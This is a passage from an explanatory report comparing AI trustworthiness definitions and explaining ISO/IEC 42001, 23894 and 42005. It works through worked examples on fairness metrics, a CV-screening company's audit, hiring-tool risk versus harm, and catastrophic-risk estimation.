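NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has its own list of characteristics, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) gives as seven: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST was revising the framework in mid-2026, so the list may change.

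The two lists overlap on reliability, safety, security, resilience, accountability, transparency and privacy. NIST's list also includes fairness and explainability. Neither is among the examples in TR 24028 or TS 5723, although *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) discusses both. The ISO/IEC list also includes availability, authenticity and usability, which reflect the definition's origin in general computing.

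Shared words can mislead more than missing ones. NIST took several definitions from TS 5723, and some of these differ from the definitions in SC 42's own documents:

- *Resilience.* In ISO/IEC 22989 this is the ability to recover quickly after an incident. NIST's version, like that in TS 5723, includes keeping functions going and degrading gracefully. A service that crashes and restarts within a minute could meet the first definition and fail the second.
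- *Reliability.* In ISO/IEC 22989 it means consistent intended behaviour. NIST's definition is about performing without failure for a given time under given conditions, so a tester has to state the period.
- *Explainability.* NIST uses the word for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, and what the output means to the user. In ISO/IEC 22989, explainability itself is about "why". The ISO/IEC report on software testing uses "interpretability" for understanding how the underlying technology works, which is close to NIST's "explainability".

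A company that tells an American customer and a European one that its model is "explainable" may therefore be making two different claims. It can avoid the problem by naming the document whose definition it uses.

### When nobody consulted the people harmed

Suppose a navigation app uses AI to send drivers around traffic jams. The company specified shorter journeys, accurate arrival times and protection of drivers' location data, and tests show that the app meets all three requirements. But it shortens journeys by sending thousands of cars a day down a residential street, where noise and accidents increase. Nobody consulted the residents, and most of them don't know why the traffic has grown.

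The residents are clearly stakeholders, because the app affects them, but they may not have expectations for it to meet. ISO/IEC TR 24028 acknowledges that having expectations of a system implies some prior knowledge of it, and that its definition of stakeholders includes people without that knowledge. It also says that people expect AI systems, like any others, not to cause unintentional harm. If this general expectation counts, the app is not trustworthy, however well it performed in the tests.

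An assessor could easily reach the opposite result. Verification compares a system with its specification, and the specification doesn't mention the street. Validation might not reveal the problem either, because the company defined the intended use as getting drivers to their destinations. An assessor applying the definition will reach the right answer only if someone identifies the residents before the tests begin and turns their interests into requirements. Even then, drivers' interest in short journeys conflicts with residents' interest in quiet streets, and the standards have no rule for deciding between them.

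### When two fairness measures conflict

A lending model can involve a conflict that consultation cannot remove. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 50 would repay and 50 would default. In group B, perhaps because its members have lower and less stable incomes, 20 would repay and 80 would default. These shares are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
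|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Approved, and would repay | 40 (80% of 50) | 16 (80% of 20) |
| Approved, and would default | 10 (20% of 50) | 16 (20% of 80) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 32, or 50% |

The model satisfies equalised odds because, in both groups, it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. But it fails another reasonable measure, often called predictive parity, which requires approved borrowers in both groups to be equally likely to repay. Four-fifths of the approved borrowers in group A repay, compared with half in group B, where the other half end up with debts they cannot pay.

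The bank could tighten its rules for group B so that it approves 12 of the 20 people who would repay and 3 of the 80 who would default. Of these 15 borrowers, 12 would repay, or 80%, which matches group A. The bank would then achieve predictive parity but no longer meet equalised odds, because a person who would repay has a 60% chance of getting a loan in group B and an 80% chance in group A.

A better model would not generally solve this, because the conflict comes from the arithmetic:

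*repayers per defaulter among those approved = (repayers ÷ defaulters in the group) × (approval rate for repayers ÷ approval rate for defaulters)*

With the original rules, this is 1 × 4 = 4 for group A and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for group B. Equalised odds makes the second factor the same for both groups, so if the first factor differs, the results must differ. The exception is a model that approves some repayers and no defaulters, which no real lender has.

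TR 24027 can help the bank calculate such measures, but the bank still has to decide which to satisfy and defend its choice. No one can verify a claim that the model is "fair" until the claim specifies a measure. Even a precise claim may be hard to check, because a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It has to estimate this, or lend to some applicants it would normally turn down.

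### Is the word too elastic to certify?

Critics can fairly object that trustworthiness is too vague to certify, because its meaning depends on the context and on whose expectations count. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) write in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that certification needs "concrete, measurable norms and standards". ISO/IEC have not provided a scale for trustworthiness as a whole, and they expressly excluded levels of trustworthiness from the scope of TR 24028.

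Developers are supposed to fill in the definition of trustworthiness for each use. ISO/IEC TR 24028 calls it insufficient to refer simply to "trustworthy AI". Developers should specify who trusts whom, and in what respect, and should review the claim when the context changes.

Autischer and colleagues show that this can work in practice. They rebuilt a system that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive film installation, and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, with detailed questions for each. In the first assessment, they found that the data had too little information about race and age to judge fairness, and technical tests then showed inconsistent performance. They changed the data and the model, and the new version met the criteria for reliability and fairness.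 They did not have time to assess the other dimensions, which include transparency and data protection, so their result supports calling the system reliable and fair by the catalogue's criteria, but not trustworthy.

The reply defends the definition convincingly but leaves a practical weakness. The developer usually chooses the expectations, and it has an interest in choosing ones that its system already meets. Requiring a written justification for thresholds, as the draft on statistical testing does, makes this harder but does not prevent it. An independent body could set the thresholds instead, which is more feasible for a narrow product, such as software that detects one disease from one type of scan, than for AI in general.

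## The AI management system: what ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation's managers choose their own thresholds, who is responsible for the AI, what staff record and what they do when something goes wrong. Like the standards on robustness and bias, it contains no numerical thresholds.

### The plan-do-check-act cycle

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to pursue its objectives and correct its mistakes. A restaurant has a simple one for keeping food cold. The owner decides that the fridges must stay below 5°C and puts a cook in charge (plan). The cook logs the temperatures twice a day (do), and the owner reads the log every month (check). If one fridge keeps getting too warm, the owner finds out why and fixes or replaces it (act), and the cycle starts again.

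ISO/IEC 42001 shares this cycle with the ISO standards for information security and quality, as Dhiman notes. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which take up about 12 of its roughly 50 pages.

| Step | Clause | What the organisation has in hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4. Context | A written scope, and a view of its roles and of who has a stake in its AI |
| Plan | 5. Leadership | An AI policy, and people with assigned responsibilities |
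| Plan | 6. Planning | Risk criteria, processes for assessing risks and impacts, a treatment plan, a statement of applicability and objectives |
| Do | 7. Support | Resources, evidence that staff are competent, and documents under version control |
| Do | 8. Operation | Results of the risk and impact assessments, and working controls |
| Check | 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audit reports and decisions from management reviews |
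| Act | 10. Improvement | Records of what went wrong and how the organisation corrected it |

The clause numbers, titles and much of the wording of ISO/IEC 42001 come from the harmonised structure, a template for management system standards. This is why, for example, every organisation that follows the AI standard must determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. Using the template does not make a document a "harmonised standard", which is a term from EU law.

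### A CV-screening company plans its system

Suppose a company with 200 employees sells software that screens CVs for employers. The software sends each CV and the job description to a language model that the company licenses from another firm. The model returns a score and a short summary, and recruiters see the applicants ranked by score.

Clause 4 requires the company to determine its roles, the interested parties and the boundaries of its management system. The company provides AI to employers and is a customer of the model's developer. The applicants are "AI subjects" in the vocabulary of ISO/IEC. The company's scope statement might read:

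> The AI management system covers the design, sale, operation and support of the CV-screening product, including its prompts, its scoring rules and the language model from an outside supplier. It does not cover AI tools that staff use for internal office work.

The company may leave out the office tools, so anyone relying on its claim to conform should read the scope first. But it is still responsible for how it manages the language model, because Clause 8 requires an organisation to control outside products and services that are relevant to its management system.

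Under clause 5, top management must issue an AI policy that includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. At a company that makes recruitment software, for example, the chief executive signs a two-page policy stating that the software advises recruiters and never rejects anyone by itself. The head of product becomes responsible for conformity with the standard and reports to the chief executive every quarter.

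Most of the planning comes under clause 6. The company identifies two risks, among others:

- The software may give lower scores to people with career breaks, many of whom took time off to care for children or relatives.
- The supplier may change the language model, so that scores shift without anyone noticing.

The company has to decide for itself which risks are acceptable. For career breaks, it chooses to test the software on pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap in one. It will accept the result if the software shortlists the CVs with a gap at least 80% as often as the others. In the first test, on 1,000 pairs, the software shortlists 300 of the CVs without a gap and 252 of those with one. The ratio is 84%, which is above the 80% minimum.

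The company must also carry out a separate assessment, with its own methods, of how the software could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. Its staff realise that a busy recruiter may never open a low-scoring CV, and they take this into account in the risk assessment. Clause 6 also requires the company to set objectives, which should be measurable if practicable. One of its objectives is to answer applicants' complaints within ten working days.

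### Annex A and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that an organisation adopts to manage a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings. It has ten control objectives, because the heading on the life cycle has two and the others have one each, although descriptions of the standard, including Dhiman's, usually mention nine.

| Heading in Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
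| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report harmful effects |
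| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Use a system only as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with suppliers |

Each control in Annex A contains the word "shall", but the annex begins by stating that organisations do not have to use them all. An organisation first determines which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks its choice against Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any. It can also design its own controls. Once it decides that a control is necessary, clause 8 requires it to implement the control and monitor whether it works.

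The organisation records these decisions in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation can justify leaving a control out if its risk assessment shows no need for it, or if no law or other external requirement calls for it. "Too expensive" would be a poor justification for omitting a control that the risk assessment had found necessary. Part of the CV-screening company's statement might look like this:

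| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included | Career breaks: the company tests pairs of CVs before each release |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Included | Career breaks: applicants can report results that seem unfair |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Included | Model changes: the contract requires 30 days' notice |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Included | Model changes: staff rescore the same 500 CVs every week |
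| The company's own control | Added | Misuse: the software has no setting for rejecting applicants by score |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Excluded | The company trains no model and sends the text of CVs to the supplier's model unchanged |

Excluding some controls would have no effect, because the main clauses contain the same requirements. If the company excluded A.5.2, the control on having an impact assessment process, it would still need one under clause 6. Similarly, if it excluded the control on having an AI policy, it would still need one under clause 5.

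### What the internal audit finds

Once the plan is in place, the company has to show that its staff are competent and know about the AI policy (clause 7). It must also carry out its assessments and apply its controls (clause 8), and check the results (clause 9). It must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. Standards Australia includes competence records, monitoring records and event logs among the documents an organisation should expect to keep.

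Clause 9 also requires internal audits. An organisation can use its own staff or hire someone, but it must choose auditors who will be objective and impartial. The head of product therefore can't audit the risk assessments that the product team wrote. The company gives the job to a finance manager with audit training, who examines the previous year's records and finds two problems.

In May the supplier replaced the language model. The weekly check caught a fall in average scores, and an engineer rewrote the prompt to bring the average back up, but nobody repeated the career-break test or the risk assessment. This omission is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, because a new model is a significant change.

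The auditor also finds that the engineer added a step that converts scanned CVs to text and fills in missing dates. The company had excluded the control on data preparation because it sent CVs to the model unchanged. That reason no longer applies, so the company has to adopt the control or find a valid reason for leaving it out.

Clause 10 requires the company to correct a nonconformity and deal with its consequences, look for the cause, check whether similar problems exist elsewhere, and later review whether the correction worked. When staff rerun the career-break test, the software shortlists 300 CVs without a gap and 228 with one. The ratio has dropped to 76%, below the company's limit. They adjust the prompt until the ratio returns to 84%, tell the employers who used the software after May, and offer to rescore the affected applicants. The cause was a release checklist that required the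 test after changes to the company's code but not after changes to the supplier's model. They correct the checklist and plan to check whether it works the next time the model changes.

The audit results then go to a management review, in which top management considers trends in audits, monitoring and nonconformities, and any changes in what interested parties need. The review must produce decisions about opportunities for improvement. Suppose the head of product proposes raising the limit from 80% to 90%. Management rejects the proposal because the extra work would delay a release, and records the decision. The company has probably still met clause 9.

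### What Annexes B, C and D add

Annex B, the longest part of the standard at 25 pages, gives guidance on each of the 38 controls. For the control on reporting concerns, for example, it recommends confidential or anonymous channels, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. It also advises an organisation to require corrective action if a supplier's component does not perform as intended. The CV-screening company may struggle to do this if its supplier is a large AI firm with thousands of customers.

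Annex B is in practice guidance, although ISO/IEC label it "normative", which normally marks text that belongs to the requirements. It repeats the controls with "should" in place of "shall", and organisations do not have to justify departing from it. The control on data preparation still has "shall", which looks like a drafting slip. Because the standard contains both requirements and guidance, it can be misdescribed. For example, the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies classes the whole standard as "Guidance/guidelines" in its entry *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026).

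Annex C is informative. It lists 11 objectives that an organisation might have, such as fairness, safety and maintainability, and seven sources of risk. One of these sources is the maturity of the technology, because people don't yet know the limits of a new technology and can become complacent about an old one. The CV-screening company could use the list to check whether it has overlooked anything, but an auditor could not fault it for ignoring the annex.

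Annex D covers the use of the AI management system in different sectors and alongside other management systems. A food producer, for instance, could combine the AI standard with ISO 22000 on food safety. ISO/IEC also point out that AI is usually only one component of a product, and advise organisations to manage safety, security and privacy for the product as a whole.

### Information security, quality and product standards

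People most often confuse ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, which companies often adopt first and which has almost the same structure. ISO/IEC 42001 is not derived from it, however. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications that use language models, describes the two as siblings under a common template. BSI explains in its marketing material that ISO/IEC 27001 protects information, while ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation's AI processes and uses it. The theft of 10,000 CVs from the screening company would be an information security failure, while software that marked down everyone with a career break would be a failure for the AI management system to address, even if the CVs were secure.

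ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is mainly about meeting customers' needs. The screening company's customers are employers, who may be satisfied with software that saves them time and finds good candidates, even if it wrongly ranks another applicant last. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to consider that applicant too, because the company's risk and impact assessments must cover consequences for individuals and societies. Europe also has a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for providers of AI systems under the EU's AI Act.

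ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations, whereas a product standard sets requirements that a laboratory can test a sample against. Autischer and colleagues contrast ISO/IEC 42001 with the Fraunhofer catalogue, which assessors use to examine one AI application at a time. The screening company can claim that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, but not that version 3 of its software does. An advertisement for "ISO 42001-certified AI" is therefore misleading, even if the company holds a genuine certificate.

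### How a logistics company went about it

In *TVS Sidekick*, Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues (2025) give a rare account of a company putting the standard into practice. Several of them work for the company, a logistics firm named TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK. It had built Sidekick, an assistant that employees use through Microsoft Teams. Sidekick searches the company's documents and code for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them.

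TVS already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It began by comparing these with the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to see what it could reuse. It found three areas that needed new work: AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continuous improvement. Leadership, roles and staff training were not among them, which suggests that the common template saves effort for a company that already follows other ISO standards.

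To assess AI risks, TVS could use its existing method for rating the likelihood and impact of information security risks. It had difficulty keeping up with new kinds of risk, so its AI team started a database of research papers that employees can search using Sidekick.

The company monitored the number of messages and users, response times and the length of conversations. Staff sent more than 500 prompts in March and April 2025 and more than 250 in May and June. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe this as continued use, but use appears to have fallen sharply. On some days the average response time reached 46 seconds.

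For continuous improvement, the team held half-hour interviews with 24 members of the IT department. Sixteen praised the way Sidekick found information in company documents, while 13 said its answers lacked technical detail. Eight raised concerns, including privacy, job security and the possible disclosure of clients' information. The team used this feedback to plan further work.

The project was still under way when the paper appeared, and the paper reports no certificate. The measurements cover whether people use Sidekick and how quickly it responds, but not how often its answers are wrong. The company regards them as a starting point for measuring performance and safety later. Interviews with people outside the IT department would also have been useful, because they may be less likely to notice a wrong answer about code or company systems.

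### Can an organisation conform and still release a harmful system?

A company can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 while knowing that its software puts some people at a disadvantage, as the CV-screening company does. Its software shortlists applicants with a career break at 84% of the rate for otherwise identical applicants, which is 48 fewer people per 1,000. If employers use it on 100,000 applicants with career breaks in a year, about 4,800 of them will miss a shortlist because of the gap in their CV.

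This is possible because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum performance for any AI system, and the organisation writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. If the screening company had set its limit at 90% instead of 80%, it would have had to reduce the risk before release, but it could have conformed with either limit.

An organisation also decides which managers can accept the risks that remain after treatment, and those managers may depend on the product's sales. The control on deployment requires an organisation to meet "appropriate requirements" before release, but the organisation decides which requirements are appropriate. If a system fails the organisation's own tests, the guidance in Annex B says the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", but does not rule out release.

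The organisation's freedom has limits. Its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including the law, so it could not simply adopt a criterion that breaches discrimination law. But the law sets that minimum, which will be lower or missing in countries where the law is weak. The robustness and bias standards leave out numbers because uses differ too much, and the same reason applies here.

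Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to measure the gap between conformity and assurance for AI that controls physical machines. They divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They also scored how mature each practice was, for example whether the company monitored and improved it over time. The company conformed on 89.9% of the items, but only 34.3% of the conforming items met the researchers' definition of high assurance. With other reasonable definitions, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. The results show that an auditor can correctly record "conforms" for a practice that is still quite weak, but they can't show how large the gap is in real firms, because the researchers invented the company and designed the scoring.

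Surve and colleagues also applied their method to an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. It had lost track of the pedestrian's position, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated and reported the incident. ISO/IEC 42001 came out two months later, so Cruise is not an example of a conforming company that caused harm, but the accident still illustrates what a management system can and can't address. Better procedures might have improved the incident reporting, but finding the fault in the vehicle's behaviour would have required technical tests of that situation, which the standard does not prescribe.

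Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that it makes harm more likely to be noticed and corrected. Without the weekly check and the audit, the screening company might not have learned that its ratio had fallen to 76%. An impact assessment makes a company consider people who are not its customers, and a reporting channel gives those people a way to complain. The records may also lead a company to choose more carefully, because if a rejected applicant sues, the minutes of the management review will show that managers considered a stricter limit and decided against it.

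Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a test that helps separate these two effects. They call part of an AI system "compliant yet ungoverned" if its operator has satisfied every applicable rule, none of the rules deals specifically with that part, and harm could arise there that the rules "would neither have prevented nor recorded". They designed the test for legal regimes, but it can also be applied to the screening company. The standard did not prevent the company from disadvantaging people with career breaks, but it did require the company to keep records of its risk assessments, so the harm would not meet the last condition.

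The reply works much better for some failures than for others. The audit caught the fall to 76% because that result broke the company's own limit. It did not flag 84% as a problem, and an audit a year later would not either. A management system is good at detecting departures from what an organisation has decided, but much less help when the decision itself was bad. The standard requires managers to review information such as complaints from applicants or pressure from customers, which might persuade them to change the limit, but it does not require them to change it.

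There is little direct evidence on whether organisations that adopt the standard cause less harm. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites one study in logistics and another in clinical settings that reported benefits after adoption, including greater resilience, a better reputation and more customer trust. Those benefits go mostly to the organisation, and customers may trust a company more just because it has adopted the standard. *LAAF* describes the evidence on adoption as thin, partly because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. A useful study would compare how often conforming and non-conforming companies release systems with serious faults, and how long each group takes to find and fix them.

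## Risk and impact: two different questions

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to ask how an AI system might affect the company's own plans and how it might harm other people. SC 42 has written guidance on the first question in ISO/IEC 23894, which covers managing risk, and on the second in ISO/IEC 42005, which covers assessing impact. The answers to the two questions can differ widely, partly because standards and laws use the word "risk" in two senses.

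### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. A retailer that launches a chatbot takes a risk in this sense because it might lose customers or gain more than it planned for. ISO/IEC 23894 uses the same definition.

Product safety law defines risk more narrowly. In the EU's AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Only harm counts, whether or not it affects the company's plans. This definition also has roots in ISO and IEC. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal analysis of the draft law, concludes that the law's risk management process seems to be inspired by ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees address safety in their standards. ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe adopted unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*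 (2024), includes a note that the different definitions often cause confusion.

The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, which the usual safety definition of harm leaves out.

### A thousand rejected applicants

Suppose a retailer uses AI to screen applications for 500 jobs. It has 50,000 qualified applicants, and the tool wrongly rejects 2% of them:

*50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000 people*

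The retailer still has 49,000 qualified applicants, or 98 for each job, so it can fill every vacancy. The tool saves €400,000 a year in recruiters' time. Managers expect about ten of the rejected applicants to bring claims costing €5,000 each, or €50,000 in total. The tool is a success when judged by the retailer's objectives.

The retailer also uses AI to forecast demand. There is a 10% chance that a bad forecast will cost it €5 million in unsold stock, so the expected loss is €500,000.

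| | Hiring tool | Forecasting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the retailer | €50,000 | €500,000 |
| People wrongly denied a chance of a job | 1,000 | 0 |
| Priority by effect on the retailer's objectives | Second | First |
| Priority by harm to people | First | Second |

The figure of 1,000 does not measure how serious the harm is. When 50,000 qualified people compete for 500 jobs, each has a 1% chance on average. The 1,000 people therefore lose about ten jobs between them, which go to other qualified applicants. If the errors are random, each person loses only a small chance of a job.

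The harm is worse if the errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose 3,000 of the qualified applicants have a disability, and they make up 600 of the 1,000 people wrongly rejected. The tool then rejects 20% of qualified disabled applicants but less than 1% of the others. The harm is also worse if many employers use the same tool, because it may reject the same person everywhere for the same bad reason. An assessment of the retailer's costs would probably reveal neither problem unless somebody sued.

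Under the ISO 31000 definition, the retailer could avoid this outcome by making fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives. Wrongful rejections would then count as a failure to meet that objective. ISO/IEC 23894 also advises organisations to consider how AI interacts with existing social patterns in ways that affect fairness, employment and human rights. But the organisation decides which objectives to adopt and how much weight to give them.

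The EU's Joint Research Centre argues that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that this is fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals. This is a fair criticism of ISO/IEC 23894's starting point, but it understates the standard's advice about people outside the organisation. European committees are writing a separate risk standard for the AI Act, prEN 18228, which defines risk in terms of harm. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committees finished a text in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission before the public enquiry. The document, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft.

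### Managing risk with ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 has the same clause structure as ISO 31000, and many of its clauses only refer the reader to the older standard, so readers need both. For example, ISO/IEC 23894 gives no AI-specific guidance on three of the eight risk management principles.

The table applies the main steps to the retailer's hiring tool.

| Step | What the organisation does | What the retailer does |
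|---|---|---|
| Context | Lists its AI systems, studies its circumstances and sets criteria for acceptable risk | Accepts an expected loss of up to €100,000 a year from each system |
| Identification | Looks for sources of risk and for what could go wrong | Notes that wrongful rejections could lead to legal claims |
| Analysis | Estimates the likelihood and consequences | Expects ten claims at €5,000 each, or €50,000 |
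| Evaluation | Compares the estimate with the criteria | Finds that €50,000 is within the limit |
| Treatment | Avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk | Accepts it and leaves the tool unchanged |
| Monitoring | Checks whether the estimates and measures still hold | Counts the claims every quarter |

Two further activities, consulting stakeholders and keeping records, continue throughout.

Much of the AI-specific advice concerns context. The governing body sets the organisation's objectives and risk appetite. Managers handle the rest, and should consider new AI laws, rights to training data, and whether staff will lose skills as AI takes over more decisions. If an AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the two. That comparison could change the retailer's view of its tool. If human recruiters mistakenly rejected 5% of qualified applicants, or 2,500 people, the tool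 has reduced mistaken rejections by 1,500.

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an introduction to the standard, describes two starting points for identifying risks: AI-related objectives and sources of risk. The standard's Annexes A and B list common examples of each. A team can therefore ask what threatens an objective such as privacy, or what a source such as poor data could damage.

The retailer has followed every step, and its monitoring will probably confirm its estimate, because rejected applicants rarely know that software made a mistake and few will make a claim. Consultation might reveal the problem. ISO/IEC 23894 warns that AI can affect more people than an organisation expected, including outsiders it had not considered, and suggests that stakeholders help define fairness criteria.

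The same steps work with a definition based on harm. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the tasks in the Act's article on risk management, including identification, analysis and evaluation, to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894. Suppose the retailer added a criterion that the tool must not wrongly reject any group at more than twice the rate of another. The tool would fail at the evaluation step, because it wrongly rejects disabled applicants at more than 20 times the rate of other applicants.

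### Assessing impact with ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005, published in Britain as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), defines an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process by which an organisation considers a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. These effects include benefits as well as harms. ISO/IEC 42005 is only guidance, although the law firm CMS refers to the standard's "key requirements" in its *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*.

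*When to do one.* The organisation decides at which stages of a system's life it will carry out assessments. According to the final draft from ISO (2025), it should consider a new one when there are changes in:

- the system's intended use or its users;
- its data, type, complexity or performance;
- the setting in which it operates;
- the law, contracts or internal policies;
- the people it affects, or the countries and sectors in which the organisation works.

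If the retailer wanted to use its recruitment tool for promotions as well, it should first reassess the tool, considering the effects on existing staff.

An organisation can also use a short initial assessment to decide which systems need a full one. This saves work, but it could screen out systems that need the full assessment. The standard's introduction notes that "seemingly benign" AI can have significant effects, and the organisation writes its own definition of "high-risk".

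*Whom to consider.* The record has separate entries for people the system directly affects and for other interested parties. CMS advises consulting users and vulnerable groups as well as internal teams. The final draft suggests that those responsible for the assessment work with lawyers, security staff and labour representatives, among others. They should also consider foreseeable misuse, taking account of how children, older people and people with disabilities may behave.

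*What to record.* The standard includes a template. The retailer's record might contain these entries:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Rank applicants for recruiters to review |
| Unintended use | Reject applicants without review |
| Data | Ten years of hiring decisions, with few disabled applicants |
| Deployment | Shops in six countries; applications in four languages |
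| People affected | Applicants directly; their families and the recruiters indirectly |
| Benefit | Applicants get a reply in two days instead of three weeks |
| Harm | The tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, 600 of them disabled |
| Measures | Recruiters review all rejected applicants who report a disability |

The assessors should also record the likelihood and size of each impact. ISO/IEC 42005 asks organisations to set their own thresholds for "sensitive uses", which can significantly harm people, and to decide who must approve those uses.

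The results then inform the organisation's wider risk assessment, where some of the information may be lost. ISO/IEC 27557 (ISO, 2022), a privacy standard, separates the effect on an individual from the consequences for the organisation, such as damage to its reputation. It explains how to include the organisational consequences in the overall risk assessment. If the retailer transferred only those consequences, the harm to 1,000 people would again become a cost of €50,000. To avoid this, the retailer could report the number of people harmed alongside the cost and set a separate limit for each.

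### Rare and very large harms

Both methods are harder to apply to the most capable AI models. Suppose a developer plans to release a model that might help someone with basic scientific training make a dangerous pathogen.

Under ISO/IEC 23894, the developer has to estimate the likelihood of an epidemic. One expert might put it at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in a million. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the first estimate implies 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second implies one. The decision could depend entirely on which expert the developer believes.

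Past experience is little help. Suppose capable models have been in use for four years without causing an epidemic. Even if the true probability were 10% a year, there would be a 66% chance of four years without one (0.9⁴). Models also change so quickly that a good safety record for this year's models is weak evidence that next year's will be safe. ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges that historical information on AI can be limited, but only advises organisations to "take this into account".

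Most of the harm would also fall outside the company. If the epidemic cost the world €1 trillion and the developer were worth €10 billion, the developer could lose at most 1% of the total. If the probability were 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer's expected annual loss would be €1 million, compared with €100 million for the world. A model that earned the developer €50 million a year would look like an excellent investment, although the expected damage would be twice the profit.

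An impact assessment deals better with this last problem, because it covers effects on society whoever bears them. But the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as resulting from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A terrorist is not an intended user, so an assessor who read this literally could leave out the worst case, though a careful one would include it under "unintended uses", which has a broader definition. The record should also include the place and languages of deployment, which is practical for a hiring tool but much less so for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different tasks. The assessor would still need a way to estimate the likelihood.

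### Were these standards built for catastrophic risk?

There is a strong case that they were not. They help an organisation manage foreseeable problems in a known setting, learn from experience and correct mistakes. With a catastrophe, the organisation may have no experience to learn from, and correction afterwards may come too late. Dhiman, who compares frameworks, also sees a widening gap between general-purpose AI and all three of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework and the AI Act.

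*CORTEX* criticises fixed risk scores for hiding the chance of extreme outcomes, and notes that ISO/IEC 42001 provides no method for scoring risk. It proposes simulating many possible outcomes instead. But it takes its failure categories from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, and a simulation cannot reliably estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

However, developers can add what is missing without abandoning the standards. ISO/IEC 23894 lets an organisation choose its own risk criteria, and these don't have to be probabilities. A developer could decide not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, unless its safeguards reliably block that help. The developer would then need to find out what the model can do, which is difficult but easier than predicting how often someone will cause an epidemic. Model evaluations, which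 are structured tests of a model's abilities and tendencies, can provide evidence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using evaluation results in the risk management activities of ISO/IEC 23894.

Researchers have extended NIST's framework in this way. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) proposed that risk and impact assessments cover factors that could lead to catastrophe. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) added guidance for developers under the framework's existing headings, including one on setting an organisation's risk tolerance.

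This shows that a developer can manage catastrophic risk seriously while following the standards, but not that the standards lead it to do so. ISO/IEC 42001 allows both loose and strict thresholds, so anyone judging a developer's approach to these risks needs to see its thresholds and test results.

### How OpenAI cites the standards

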